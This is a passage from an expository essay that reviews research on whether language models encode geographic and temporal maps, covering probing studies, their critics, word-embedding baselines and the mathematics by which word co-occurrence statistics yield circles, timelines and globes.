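This evidence is weak because a more elaborate set of features would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model has a feature for East Asia as well as one for Japan. A probe fitted without Japan would still learn from China and Korea where East Asia is, so it would put Japanese places near those countries, in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but not in Japan. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their test doesn't rule out a hierarchy of features like this, whose boundaries need not follow those of countries or decades.

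They themselves conjecture something similar, that the model has a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. A model with only a few large regions would not have much of a map. But if it had many overlapping regions of different sizes, nearby places would share more of them than distant places do, and it would be hard to say what a map would add.

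The results for dates look much stronger, since leaving out a whole century barely changes the error. However, this may be an easier test. A probe fitted without people who died in the fifteenth century is still fitted on people who died in the fourteenth and sixteenth, and the missing people probably have something in common with both groups. Leaving out everyone who died after 1800 would be a harder test.

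The same worry applies to different types of thing. The model might have one direction for the latitudes of cities and an unrelated one for the latitudes of lakes, and the probe might be adding them together. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one type at a time when training the probe. For Llama-2-70B, the average error on the world list rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures of different occupations it didn't change. Artworks were the main exception, with a rise from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put artworks of the missing type in roughly the right order, so Gurnee and Tegmark think it was mostly dating them all too early or too late.

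To limit how much a probe could memorize, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to a compressed version of the activations, keeping only the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes had a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights. As more directions were added, the probes began to order places and dates correctly well before they predicted the actual values accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that the probe needs its other weights mainly to convert this representation to degrees and years. But broad regional features could also produce this pattern if differences between continents are among the largest differences between the activations for place names.

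### What Gurnee and Tegmark claimed

Gurnee and Tegmark changed their claims between versions of the paper. In an early abstract, which Marcus quotes, they conclude that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In another version, they claim only "preliminary evidence" that the models learn a coherent model of the process that generated their data, and say that "further investigation is needed". In the abstract for ICLR 2024, the machine learning conference where they presented the work, they no longer mention that process and instead ask whether language models learn "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world".

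The probes show only that a model's activations vary with the real locations of places. They don't show whether the activations refer to those places, so using the word "grounded" is not enough to answer Bender and Koller.

Tegmark was bolder on social media, where he announced the paper by writing that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, "quite literally". Bender replied that something isn't a world model just because it can be laid over a map, at least in the sense that matters for understanding language. She was more struck by how few points there were from the Global South. That shortage has more to do with the list of names than with Llama-2, since Gurnee and Tegmark took the names from English Wikipedia and acknowledge that this skews the list towards English-speaking countries.

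Whether Tegmark was right about parrots depends on what counts as a "model of the world", a phrase Bender and colleagues had used. If an organized body of information about where things are is enough, the probing results are evidence that Llama-2 has such a model, but they don't show whether it uses that model to produce text. If a model has to support predictions about what would happen if something changed, the results provide little evidence either way. Gurnee and Tegmark write in their paper that the representations they found "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right".

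They make one strong claim in the paper's discussion, that "next token prediction alone is sufficient for learning a literal map of the world", given a large enough model and enough data. This bears directly on the signal claim because, if it is true, text contains enough information to work out a good deal of geography, whatever else it lacks. The block holdouts support a weaker version, in which the model learns which places are near each other and the labels supply some of the rest.

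Gurnee and Tegmark also say that the "true extent and structure" of the representations "remain unclear". The lists of names they used include many that the models may never have learned anything about. They found individual neurons that track location or date, and took these as strong evidence that the models use this information. But the models had trouble with basic questions about how places and dates relate unless they could reason in several steps, which made it hard to test how they use it.

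Some researchers thought the result was true but unsurprising. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder called the map "a pretty cool finding" but pointed out that much older and simpler models had already captured geographic relationships.

### Maps without a trained probe

Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on tens of thousands of labelled names, so it is hard to separate what the model contributes from what the labels contribute. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only a handful of labelled names. They studied commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a text into a single vector, mainly for search. The researchers worked with these final vectors because the companies do not give outsiders access to the models' internal activations.

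To measure how far north a place is, they choose a few pairs of places at opposite extremes, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic and Cape Horn at the tip of South America. They subtract the southern vector from the northern one in each pair and add up the differences:

d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The result, d, is a direction in the space of vectors. The score of any other place is the cosine similarity between its vector c and d, which measures how closely the two point the same way:

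score(c) = (c · d) / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

A place scores highly if its vector resembles those of the northern places more than those of the southern ones. The method ranks places rather than estimating their latitudes in degrees.

They compared the rankings with the true order using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With a model from Google and only two pairs of places for each direction, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, so about 81% of pairs were in the right order from south to north and about 90% from west to east. When they stretched the scores to fit a world map, Stonehenge and Machu Picchu were close to their real positions. The Statue of Liberty was far from its real position, possibly because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

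No one could work out the layout of the world's countries from two pairs of places, so this is better evidence than a trained probe that the arrangement comes from the model. It doesn't show how the model acquired the arrangement, which may arise simply because texts about San Francisco resemble texts about Denver more than they resemble texts about Delhi.

Feuerstein and colleagues got similar results for dates, using State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of early and late speeches, τ was 0.79 for a model from Voyage AI and 0.59 for an older one from OpenAI. They then tried news articles from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging the vectors for each day. The method was good at ordering days between the early and late examples, but failed on days before or after them. The researchers conclude that the direction they found reflects how news topics changed over that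 period, rather than "a universal, abstract 'time' axis".

This is a reason to be careful with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for centuries, where the probe had usually been trained on the centuries before and after the one being tested. It is not a direct test of that result, because the date of a news story differs in kind from the year Cleopatra died, as does an average over a day's articles from an activation at the end of a name.

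### Does longitude wrap around?

Fiji is at about 178 degrees east and Samoa at about 172 degrees west. They are only 10 degrees apart on the globe, but their longitudes, written as 178 and −172, differ by 350. The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, objected that Gurnee and Tegmark's model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180, "with no idea that it circles back on itself". But Gurnee and Tegmark chose to label longitude that way, and a probe fitted to a flat map will produce a flat map. Their result leaves open whether a different probe could find a round map in the model.

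Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether the vectors of well-known cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list contain longitude only as a straight line with its ends in the Pacific. They split the cities into three stretches, running east from Manhattan to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific back to Manhattan. If longitude were only a straight line, their method of ranking the cities should fail on the last stretch, because Auckland and Honolulu would be at opposite ends of the line. Instead, that stretch had the best ranking, with a τ of 0.848, compared with 0.788 for the first and 0.451 for the second.

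Part of this result could come from the country names, which the researchers included with each city, as in "Manhattan, United States". The Pacific separates the countries in the last stretch into two obvious groups. If the groups were of equal size, putting the Asian and Pacific cities before the American ones, with a random order within each group, would give a τ of about 0.5. The actual score is well above that, so there is probably some order within the groups, although a model could produce much of that order by putting a few more countries in sequence. Separate rankings also can't show that the three stretches form a circle. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model "may be capturing" one, and are working on a version of the method that uses a circle instead of a line.

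The post *There is a globe in your LLM* describes a more direct approach. Its author fitted a linear probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's world list using a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but replaced latitude and longitude with three coordinates that give a place's position on a sphere of radius 1:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)
y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)
z = sin(latitude)

On these coordinates, Fiji and Samoa are close together. The blogger first removed about 7,000 places that the model could not assign to the right country, which excluded some of the names the model may have learned nothing about. On places left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by an average of 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. This model had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike the base models that Gurnee and Tegmark used, so it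 is a slightly less clean test of learning from text alone.

The result shows that a linear probe can read a globe from a language model about as easily as a flat map, but not that the model's own arrangement is round. A probe that relied on separate country features could produce a globe in the same way, by giving each country three coordinates instead of two. To rule that out, researchers would have to leave whole countries out of the probe's training data again, preferably including some on both sides of the date line.

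## How do locations and dates get into word statistics?

Llama-2 may have learned some coordinates from web pages that list them, but researchers made rough maps from text long before large language models existed, using methods too simple to look up a coordinate. These methods worked because writers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, such as Memphis and Nashville more often than Memphis and Seattle. Mathematicians have since worked out how patterns like this can produce a map, a timeline or a circle of months.

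### Maps from newspapers

The psychologists Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to locate 50 large American cities using samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. Two city names get similar vectors if they appear with similar words, even if they never appear in the same paragraph.

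Louwerse and Zwaan measured how similar the vectors were for every pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which lays items out on a flat sheet so that similar ones are close together. There was no probe to fit, and they needed the real coordinates only to check the result. These are the correlations between positions on the sheet and real positions, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship:

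| Source of the map | Longitude | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Short phrases from the web | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 28 students in Memphis | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The newspaper maps are poor, and much less accurate than the averaged guesses of students who marked the cities on a sheet of paper. But all the correlations are higher than chance would easily explain.

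Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. A shared state name doesn't affect this count. The correlations were about as high as before, although this cruder method needed 250,000 times as much text.

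Multidimensional scaling finds two directions in which the cities differ, but even with better data it would not show which is north–south, or which end is north. A mirror image of the United States would fit the similarities equally well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes the same criticism of this early work, saying that the text gave no information about absolute locations.

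### Which facts leave a trace?

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to labels, as later probing studies would. The model predicted hundreds of facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from static word embeddings, learned with the word2vec method from 100 billion words of news. They tested the predictions on places they had left out of the fitting.

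Latitude and longitude were the numerical facts predicted most accurately from the word vectors. When countries were ranked by predicted latitude or longitude, a country left out of training was typically 7% of the list's length away from its true rank, compared with 30% for guessing the average. For cities, distances calculated from the predicted coordinates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real distances. The raw similarity of the vectors tracked distance much less closely, with a correlation of 0.45 in absolute value.

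The facts that Gupta and colleagues failed to predict help explain why they could predict others. The vectors did not help predict a country's numeric ISO code, which roughly follows alphabetical order. They did help predict international dialling codes, which look just as arbitrary, because codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. Gupta and colleagues also predicted income per person better than the total size of an economy, presumably because people write differently about rich and poor countries. They call facts "contextually supported" when the words around a name tend to vary with them.

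A static embedding of "Spain" adds up the contexts of every mention of the country, so a single sentence giving its ISO code has little effect. The embedding can reflect Spain's latitude even if no sentence states it, because thousands of sentences mention Spain alongside beaches, harvests and neighbouring countries. A large language model can also memorize individual sentences, so it can learn a coordinate either from these patterns or from a sentence that states it.

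Predictions of countries' founding dates were slightly worse than guessing the average. Gupta and colleagues blame a shortage of labels, since their database had founding dates for only about 61 countries. They had more data on when countries adopted their national anthems, and those predictions were better than guessing the average.

The vectors also contain mistakes that a map-reader would not make. Gupta and colleagues' model put the Pacific islands of Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Mauritius and the Seychelles, probably because people write about all of them as beautiful tropical islands.

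Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, asked whether newer models had improved on this. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, put each name into simple sentences such as "She moved to X", and fitted probes to the activations of several small language models. For comparison, they also fitted probes to word2vec embeddings, then repeated the fitting for every model with the cities' coordinates shuffled.

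With a linear probe, the average error was 3,447 kilometres for word2vec, 3,077 for the larger version of BERT and 4,498 for GPT-2. With shuffled coordinates, the error was about 6,900. A small nonlinear probe reduced word2vec's error to 2,612 kilometres, the lowest of any model. The probes often got the continent right but were far too imprecise to identify most countries. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode "limited geographic information" and that processing context gave no clear advantage over word2vec.

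The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, which was trained on about 3.3 billion words, while the word2vec embeddings were trained on 150 billion. Liétard and colleagues also found that the larger versions of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, did better than the smaller ones. They took this as a sign that the text contains the information and a better learner can find it.

Information about location could get into word statistics in several ways. People write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", which links two cities in different countries. Texts also link cities that share a municipality or appear in reports of the same natural disaster. Each mention reveals little about where a city is, but a model might piece together a fairly detailed map from hundreds of thousands of them.

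### From distances to waves

This story is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a linear probe can recover a coordinate. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) provides a mathematical explanation.

They start with a table M that has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be how common each word is on its own. If the words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The entry for the pair measures the departure from this:

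Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often.

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one for each word. If you multiply each number by the matching entry in any one word's row of M and add up the results, you get that word's own number times a constant λ, the eigenvalue, which is the same for every word. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues describe the main patterns in the table. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns these patterns. If φ is one of the main eigenvectors, word i's embedding contains the number √|λ| × φ(i), with one such number for each eigenvector that the embedding has room for.

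Karkada and colleagues found that English Wikipedia approximately has what they call translation symmetry, in which the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are. If the symmetry were exact, January and February would have the same entry as November and December, and moving every month along by one would leave the table unchanged.

A little trigonometry shows what the eigenvectors must then be. Number the months from 0 to 11, and write C(d) for the entry of two months that are d apart. Give month j the number cos(30° × j), which makes one complete wave over the year. When one adds up month j's row, the months d steps before and after it together contribute

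C(d) × [cos(30°(j + d)) + cos(30°(j − d))] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) × cos(30°j)

The right-hand side is month j's number, cos(30°j), times a factor that depends on d but not on j. This is true at every distance, so the whole sum is also month j's number times a constant, and the wave is an eigenvector of the table of months. The same argument works for a sine wave, and for waves that repeat two, three or more times a year.

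The argument assumes just that months are evenly spaced in a cycle and that only the distance between them matters. It would work equally well for days of the week or colours around a colour wheel.

### The twelve months

How strongly each wave shows up in the embeddings depends on how quickly C falls as months get further apart. In Wikipedia the fall is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues treat the year as having a length of 2 and let a number σ set the rate, so σ = 0.5 means that the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months. The wave that repeats n times a year then has the amplitude

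aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 0.5, the amplitude is about 0.54 for the yearly wave, 0.30 for the twice-yearly wave and 0.21 for the next. The formula is exact only for a very large number of words, but summing over just twelve months gives nearly the same values, 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23.

Each wave comes as a cosine and a sine, so it supplies two numbers in a month's embedding. These are the first four numbers for some of the months, counting January as the start of the cycle:

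| Month | Yearly cosine | Yearly sine | Twice-yearly cosine | Twice-yearly sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.54 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| February | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| April | 0 | 0.54 | −0.30 | 0 |
| July | −0.54 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −0.54 | −0.30 | 0 |

Plotting only the yearly columns puts the months on a circle, with January opposite July. Adding the twice-yearly cosine as height raises January and July and lowers April and October, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle. The later waves add smaller, faster ripples.

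Karkada and colleagues found this shape in embeddings made from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The word "May" was out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, so they excluded it when computing the main directions. In Gemma, the distortion faded when they put each month in the sentence "The month of the year is x". A static embedding can't make that correction, and the theory doesn't yet explain how a language model makes it.

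### From waves to a coordinate

A probe for dates or latitudes has to turn these waves back into a number that rises steadily. It can do so because any steady rise is a sum of waves. For a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The embedding already contains all the sines on the right, multiplied by their amplitudes. A linear probe only has to weight them suitably and add them up. It would reach an R² of 0.61 with one sine, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten.

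Most of the remaining error comes from the ends, because the end of each wave meets its start, as December meets January, while the two ends of the coordinate don't meet. Historical years don't loop in this way, and Karkada and colleagues show that the waves for years have slightly different lengths, which fit a straight line better. With σ = 0.5, the broadest wave alone would give an R² of about 0.92.

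This explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could decode places and dates from a few of the directions along which Llama-2's activations vary most. If the theory applies to Llama-2, those directions contain the broadest waves, which are enough to put names in roughly the right order. One or two broad trends can therefore produce a high R².

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020. They fitted a linear probe to 60 of the years and tested it on 60 others. As they gave the probe more waves, its error on the fitted years fell at about the rate they had calculated. Once the probe had as many weights as years to fit, they needed the usual penalty on large weights to keep it from memorizing those years. The timeline had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their word statistics depend on more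 than distance in time.

The evidence for places is less exact. The 48 states of the mainland United States are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues could not derive simple formulas for them. They built an artificial table in which association falls with distance and computed its main eigenvectors. They chose the table's two settings by eye. The eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other, and so do the main patterns in embeddings of the states' names. In Gemma, they had to set aside the strongest pattern, which only separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest. The match suggests that the same process applies to places, but similar-looking maps are weaker evidence than curves that agree with a formula.

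### Erasing the direct evidence

If the circle came only from sentences such as "The shop is closed in January and February", removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the table rather than the text. They replaced the entry for every pair of months with 0, the value for two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. They then made new embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word.

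The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their new embeddings were close to the real entries that the researchers had erased.

The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Two months that are never mentioned together still have similar statistics if both often occur with "snow" and "skiing". Louwerse and Zwaan used the same kind of indirect evidence when they compared cities that might never appear in the same paragraph.

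To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues suppose that there is a hidden variable t, the time of year, which affects how often people use each word. Word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is high near 0 and falls away on either side. If t is all that connects the words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

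where K depends only on the gap between the two peak seasons. Translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of the hidden variable, and the researchers no longer have to assume it.

The model also explains why erasing the months has so little effect. The table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries, and only 144 of them pair months with months. As the number of seasonal words grows, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow too, but the change caused by the erasure stays the same size. In the limit, the main eigenvectors don't change at all.

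In a smaller version of the experiment, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, and again erased the entries between months. The months came out in the right order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost. This is good evidence that the order comes from the seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues expect the same to be true of geography, where many words belong to a region, but they did not repeat the erasure with places.

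### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is any way of exchanging the words that leaves the table of associations unchanged, such as moving every month along by one. Given a complete set of such exchanges, called a group, Storan and colleagues can calculate which patterns the embeddings must be built from. For the months, these are the waves that Karkada and colleagues found.

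Storan and colleagues also treated the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales as words. Their table of which chords occur together has 300 independent entries. It would have only 19 if it stayed the same both when every chord was moved up by the same interval and when major and minor were swapped by turning the chords upside down. A table simplified in this way reproduces the real one with an R² of 0.82. From the simplified table they derived the circle of fifths, a diagram musicians use to show which keys are closely related, and the chords' real embeddings matched it almost perfectly.

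Storan and colleagues' other example is closer to a map of the world. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which are close together in the sky. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three broadest are the coordinates x, y and z, which are enough to produce a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that finer harmonics would follow, and found them in the expected order in five of the seven models.

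They then looked for the sphere in ordinary text. It appeared, much less sharply, in four stargazing guides totalling only 131,000 tokens. They had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because stars close together in the sky tended to occur together in them, so some resemblance to a sphere was to be expected. A comparison with a Wikipedia sample 130 times as large is more informative. In that sample, the association between names had no detectable relationship with position in the sky, because most uses of the names had nothing to do with stars. The amount of text seems to matter less than whether its writers had a reason to mention neighbouring stars together.

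The same mathematics would apply to cities if the association between two cities depended only on the distance between them around the Earth. The broadest patterns would then be the three coordinates that *There is a globe in your LLM* read from Llama-3. Storan and colleagues did not test this, and languages, borders and oceans must distort the pattern to some extent. They also point out that most families of words have no obvious symmetry. Their theorems, like those of Karkada and colleagues, are about word embeddings, and only experiments can show how far they hold for a language model's activations.

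### Word statistics or the world?

A sceptic can argue that word statistics explain the decoded maps. The probabilities in the parrot definition, which describe how words go together, are enough to produce a circle of months, a timeline and probably a rough map. Finding a map in Llama-2 therefore doesn't show that the model has anything more than these probabilities, and it would help to know how well static embeddings do on the same names.

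The probabilities have this shape because facts about the world affect what people write. Journalists write about Memphis and Nashville together because people drive between the two cities and storms and music tours reach both, not because of any rule of English. Likewise, people write about skiing in December because there is snow. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the time of year is one such fact, and the embeddings recover it from the writing. Michael had described the same kind of inference with his hidden Markov models.

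These two readings are compatible. The geometry comes from word statistics, which depend on both how the world is arranged and how people talk about it. Where the way people talk doesn't match the arrangement, the embeddings reflect the talk, as they did with Nauru and the world wars. A long series of novels about an invented country could presumably produce a similar map.

The presence of this information in text matters for the signal claim, and the erasure experiment is especially hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that claim. Karkada and colleagues go further, writing that language models evidently develop "a form of perceptual grounding" and citing models that arrange colours in a wheel. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, though, this is relational grounding, because a colour wheel made from text links colour words to other words.

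These statistics can't supply the direction of time. The association between two months is the same whichever comes first, so a circle that runs backwards from December to January fits the table just as well. A language model also processes word order, and sentences such as "February comes after January", which may settle the direction. But such a sentence relates the months through another word, "after", and a learner would still have to find out whether "after" means earlier or later.

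## Do the probes find more than word associations?

Static embeddings contain a rough map of the world, so a probe's good score on Llama-2 might reflect little more than the word associations those embeddings capture. Checking this requires comparing the score with that of a much simpler system on the same names. A probe can also score well because of what it learns in its own training, a problem researchers had studied for years before anyone extracted a map.

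### Labels that mean nothing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on read grammar from a language model or learn it themselves. They used a model called ELMo and 45 grammatical labels. For comparison, they created a control task, in which each distinct word got a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might be number 12 throughout. Nothing about English determines these labels, so a probe can only memorize which word has which.

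A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's success with real labels is weak evidence about ELMo because it predicted the random labels nearly as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better scores on the real labels than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

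Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that the method assumes a model's activations contain nothing about the random task. But activations often identify the word, which alone determines the random label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

In the grammar experiment, most words in the test sentences had also appeared in the sentences used for fitting. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, each place appears only once, so no test place was used for fitting, but the countries appear in both sets. A matching control would therefore move whole countries at random, so that Norway and everything in it might end up where New Zealand is. A probe that relied on separate country features would reproduce this false map as well as the true one. Giving every place its own random coordinates would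 be too weak a control, because the probe could not have memorized the test places' coordinates and would be certain to fail.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls like this for probes on a model's step-by-step reasoning. They test whether a probe detects only how far into the reasoning an internal state came from. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Applying the second control to a map would mean shuffling coordinates among the places in each country. A probe that did as well on the shuffled map as on the real one would be detecting only the country.

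### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Gurnee and Tegmark in October 2023. He had little doubt about their results but disagreed with their interpretation, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He thought nobody needed a large language model to learn from text that Dallas and Austin belong together. He held that a model must be usable for other purposes, such as navigation or answering new questions. He cited a joke by the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati about Google Search. The number of pages a search finds correlates to some extent with physical facts, but nobody serious thinks Google Search has a model of physics.

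Ernie Davis, whom Marcus consulted, suggested asking the language model for the distance between a city that the probe put in the Atlantic and one that it put in the right place. If the model uses the decoded map, its answer should be wrong in the same way as the map. Davis said he would bet at very long odds that it wouldn't be.

This is a good way to find out whether a model uses the map. But Marcus also treats the cities in the Atlantic as a sign that the model has no real map, and they are poor evidence of that. Suppose the activations for "London" leave it unclear whether the name means the city in England or the one in Ontario. A probe fitted to minimize squared error does best by predicting a point between the two, which is in the Atlantic, even if nothing in the model places London there.

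Gurnee and Tegmark had partly anticipated the criticism. They accepted that earlier researchers had found geography in text, but said that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found "fairly weak correlations". They also didn't claim that the map was a causal model.

Marcus added that it wasn't clear that large language models do any better than older techniques. Ruder said that recent models have to be compared with earlier ones to know whether they are more spatially aware. Neither had scores for older and newer systems on the same names.

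### Simpler vectors on the same names

Barenholtz (2026) made this comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. The revised version drops an earlier analysis of 272 cities and uses the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released, divided into the same fitting and test sets. Barenholtz first repeated their experiment with Llama-2-7B and got almost the same scores as they did, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

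He then fitted the same kind of probe to three sets of static word vectors, GloVe, word2vec and fastText. If a name had several words, he averaged their vectors. The probes reached an R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for coordinates, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. So probes on Llama-2 do considerably better than probes on the older word vectors, contrary to what Marcus suspected. But a probe can get more than half of Llama-2's score from averaged static vectors.

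Averaging is a crude way to represent a name. The average for "St. Peter's Basilica" mixes one particular church with everyone called Peter. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each thing, or entity, that Wikipedia describes. The Paris in Texas and the Paris in France no longer share a vector, though each vector is still fixed. These are the results for the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector:

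| Source of the vectors | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Median error, km | Year of death R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, words averaged | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
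| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For dates, the entity vectors do better than Pythia, and their R² is too close to Llama-2's to tell the two apart. For places, the entity vectors match Pythia's R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. The two measures can disagree because R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it more than thousands of small errors do. Pythia probably puts most places closer to their true positions than the entity vectors do, but gets a minority badly wrong. R² alone doesn't show this difference, or that Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the entity vectors'.

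These results also help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose through the first half of the layers. Most of the improvement comes from processing in the layers, not just from combining the tokens of each name. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's initial vectors over all the tokens of each name, before any layer had processed them, the scores were only about as good as those of the static embeddings. But an average of "Los" and "Angeles" doesn't single out the city. Since the entity vectors do so well, much of what the layers add may be identifying which thing a name stands for.

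### A convincing map from countries alone

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might learn where each country is. Barenholtz calculated how high a score this could produce. He used an oracle, a predictor that is given the true country of every test place and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the fitting set.

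Suppose those averages are 64 degrees north for Norway, 28 degrees north for Egypt and 41 degrees south for New Zealand. The oracle then makes these predictions for six test cities, whose true latitudes average 17:

| City | True latitude | Country average | Squared error | Squared distance from 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | 70 | 64 | 36 | 2,809 |
| Oslo | 60 | 64 | 16 | 1,849 |
| Alexandria | 31 | 28 | 9 | 196 |
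| Aswan | 24 | 28 | 16 | 49 |
| Auckland | −37 | −41 | 16 | 2,916 |
| Dunedin | −46 | −41 | 25 | 3,969 |
| Sum | | | 118 | 11,788 |

R² is 1 − 118/11,788 = 0.99. The six cities would look well placed on a world map, but the oracle puts Tromsø and Oslo at the same latitude, although Tromsø is some 1,100 kilometres further north. A probe could produce the same map from a language model whose only information about each city's location was a separate feature for its country.

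On the real list, the oracle reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2 reaches 0.88 for both, so assigning every place to the right country would beat the probe even with no ordering within countries. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removes any order within a country, but it also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country. The corrections outweighed the lost order, and R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

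His similar result for dates is less interesting. An oracle given only the century of a person's death reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The standard deviation of death dates is about 29 years within a century, if deaths are spread evenly, and about 480 years across all the people with entity vectors. The century alone therefore accounts for 1 − (29/480)² = 0.996 of the variation, regardless of what the model has learned. Any long timeline cut into about thirty slices would give a similar number. A model that could put everyone in the right century would still have learned a lot of history, even if it could not order the deaths within each century.

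### Is Tromsø north of Oslo?

A map should also get the order of places within a country right. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then measured how well the remainders correlated. For Llama-2, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For Pythia it was 0.20 and 0.12, and for GloVe it was about 0.05. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in latitude within countries. For people who died in the same century, the correlation was at most 0.12 for all of these models.

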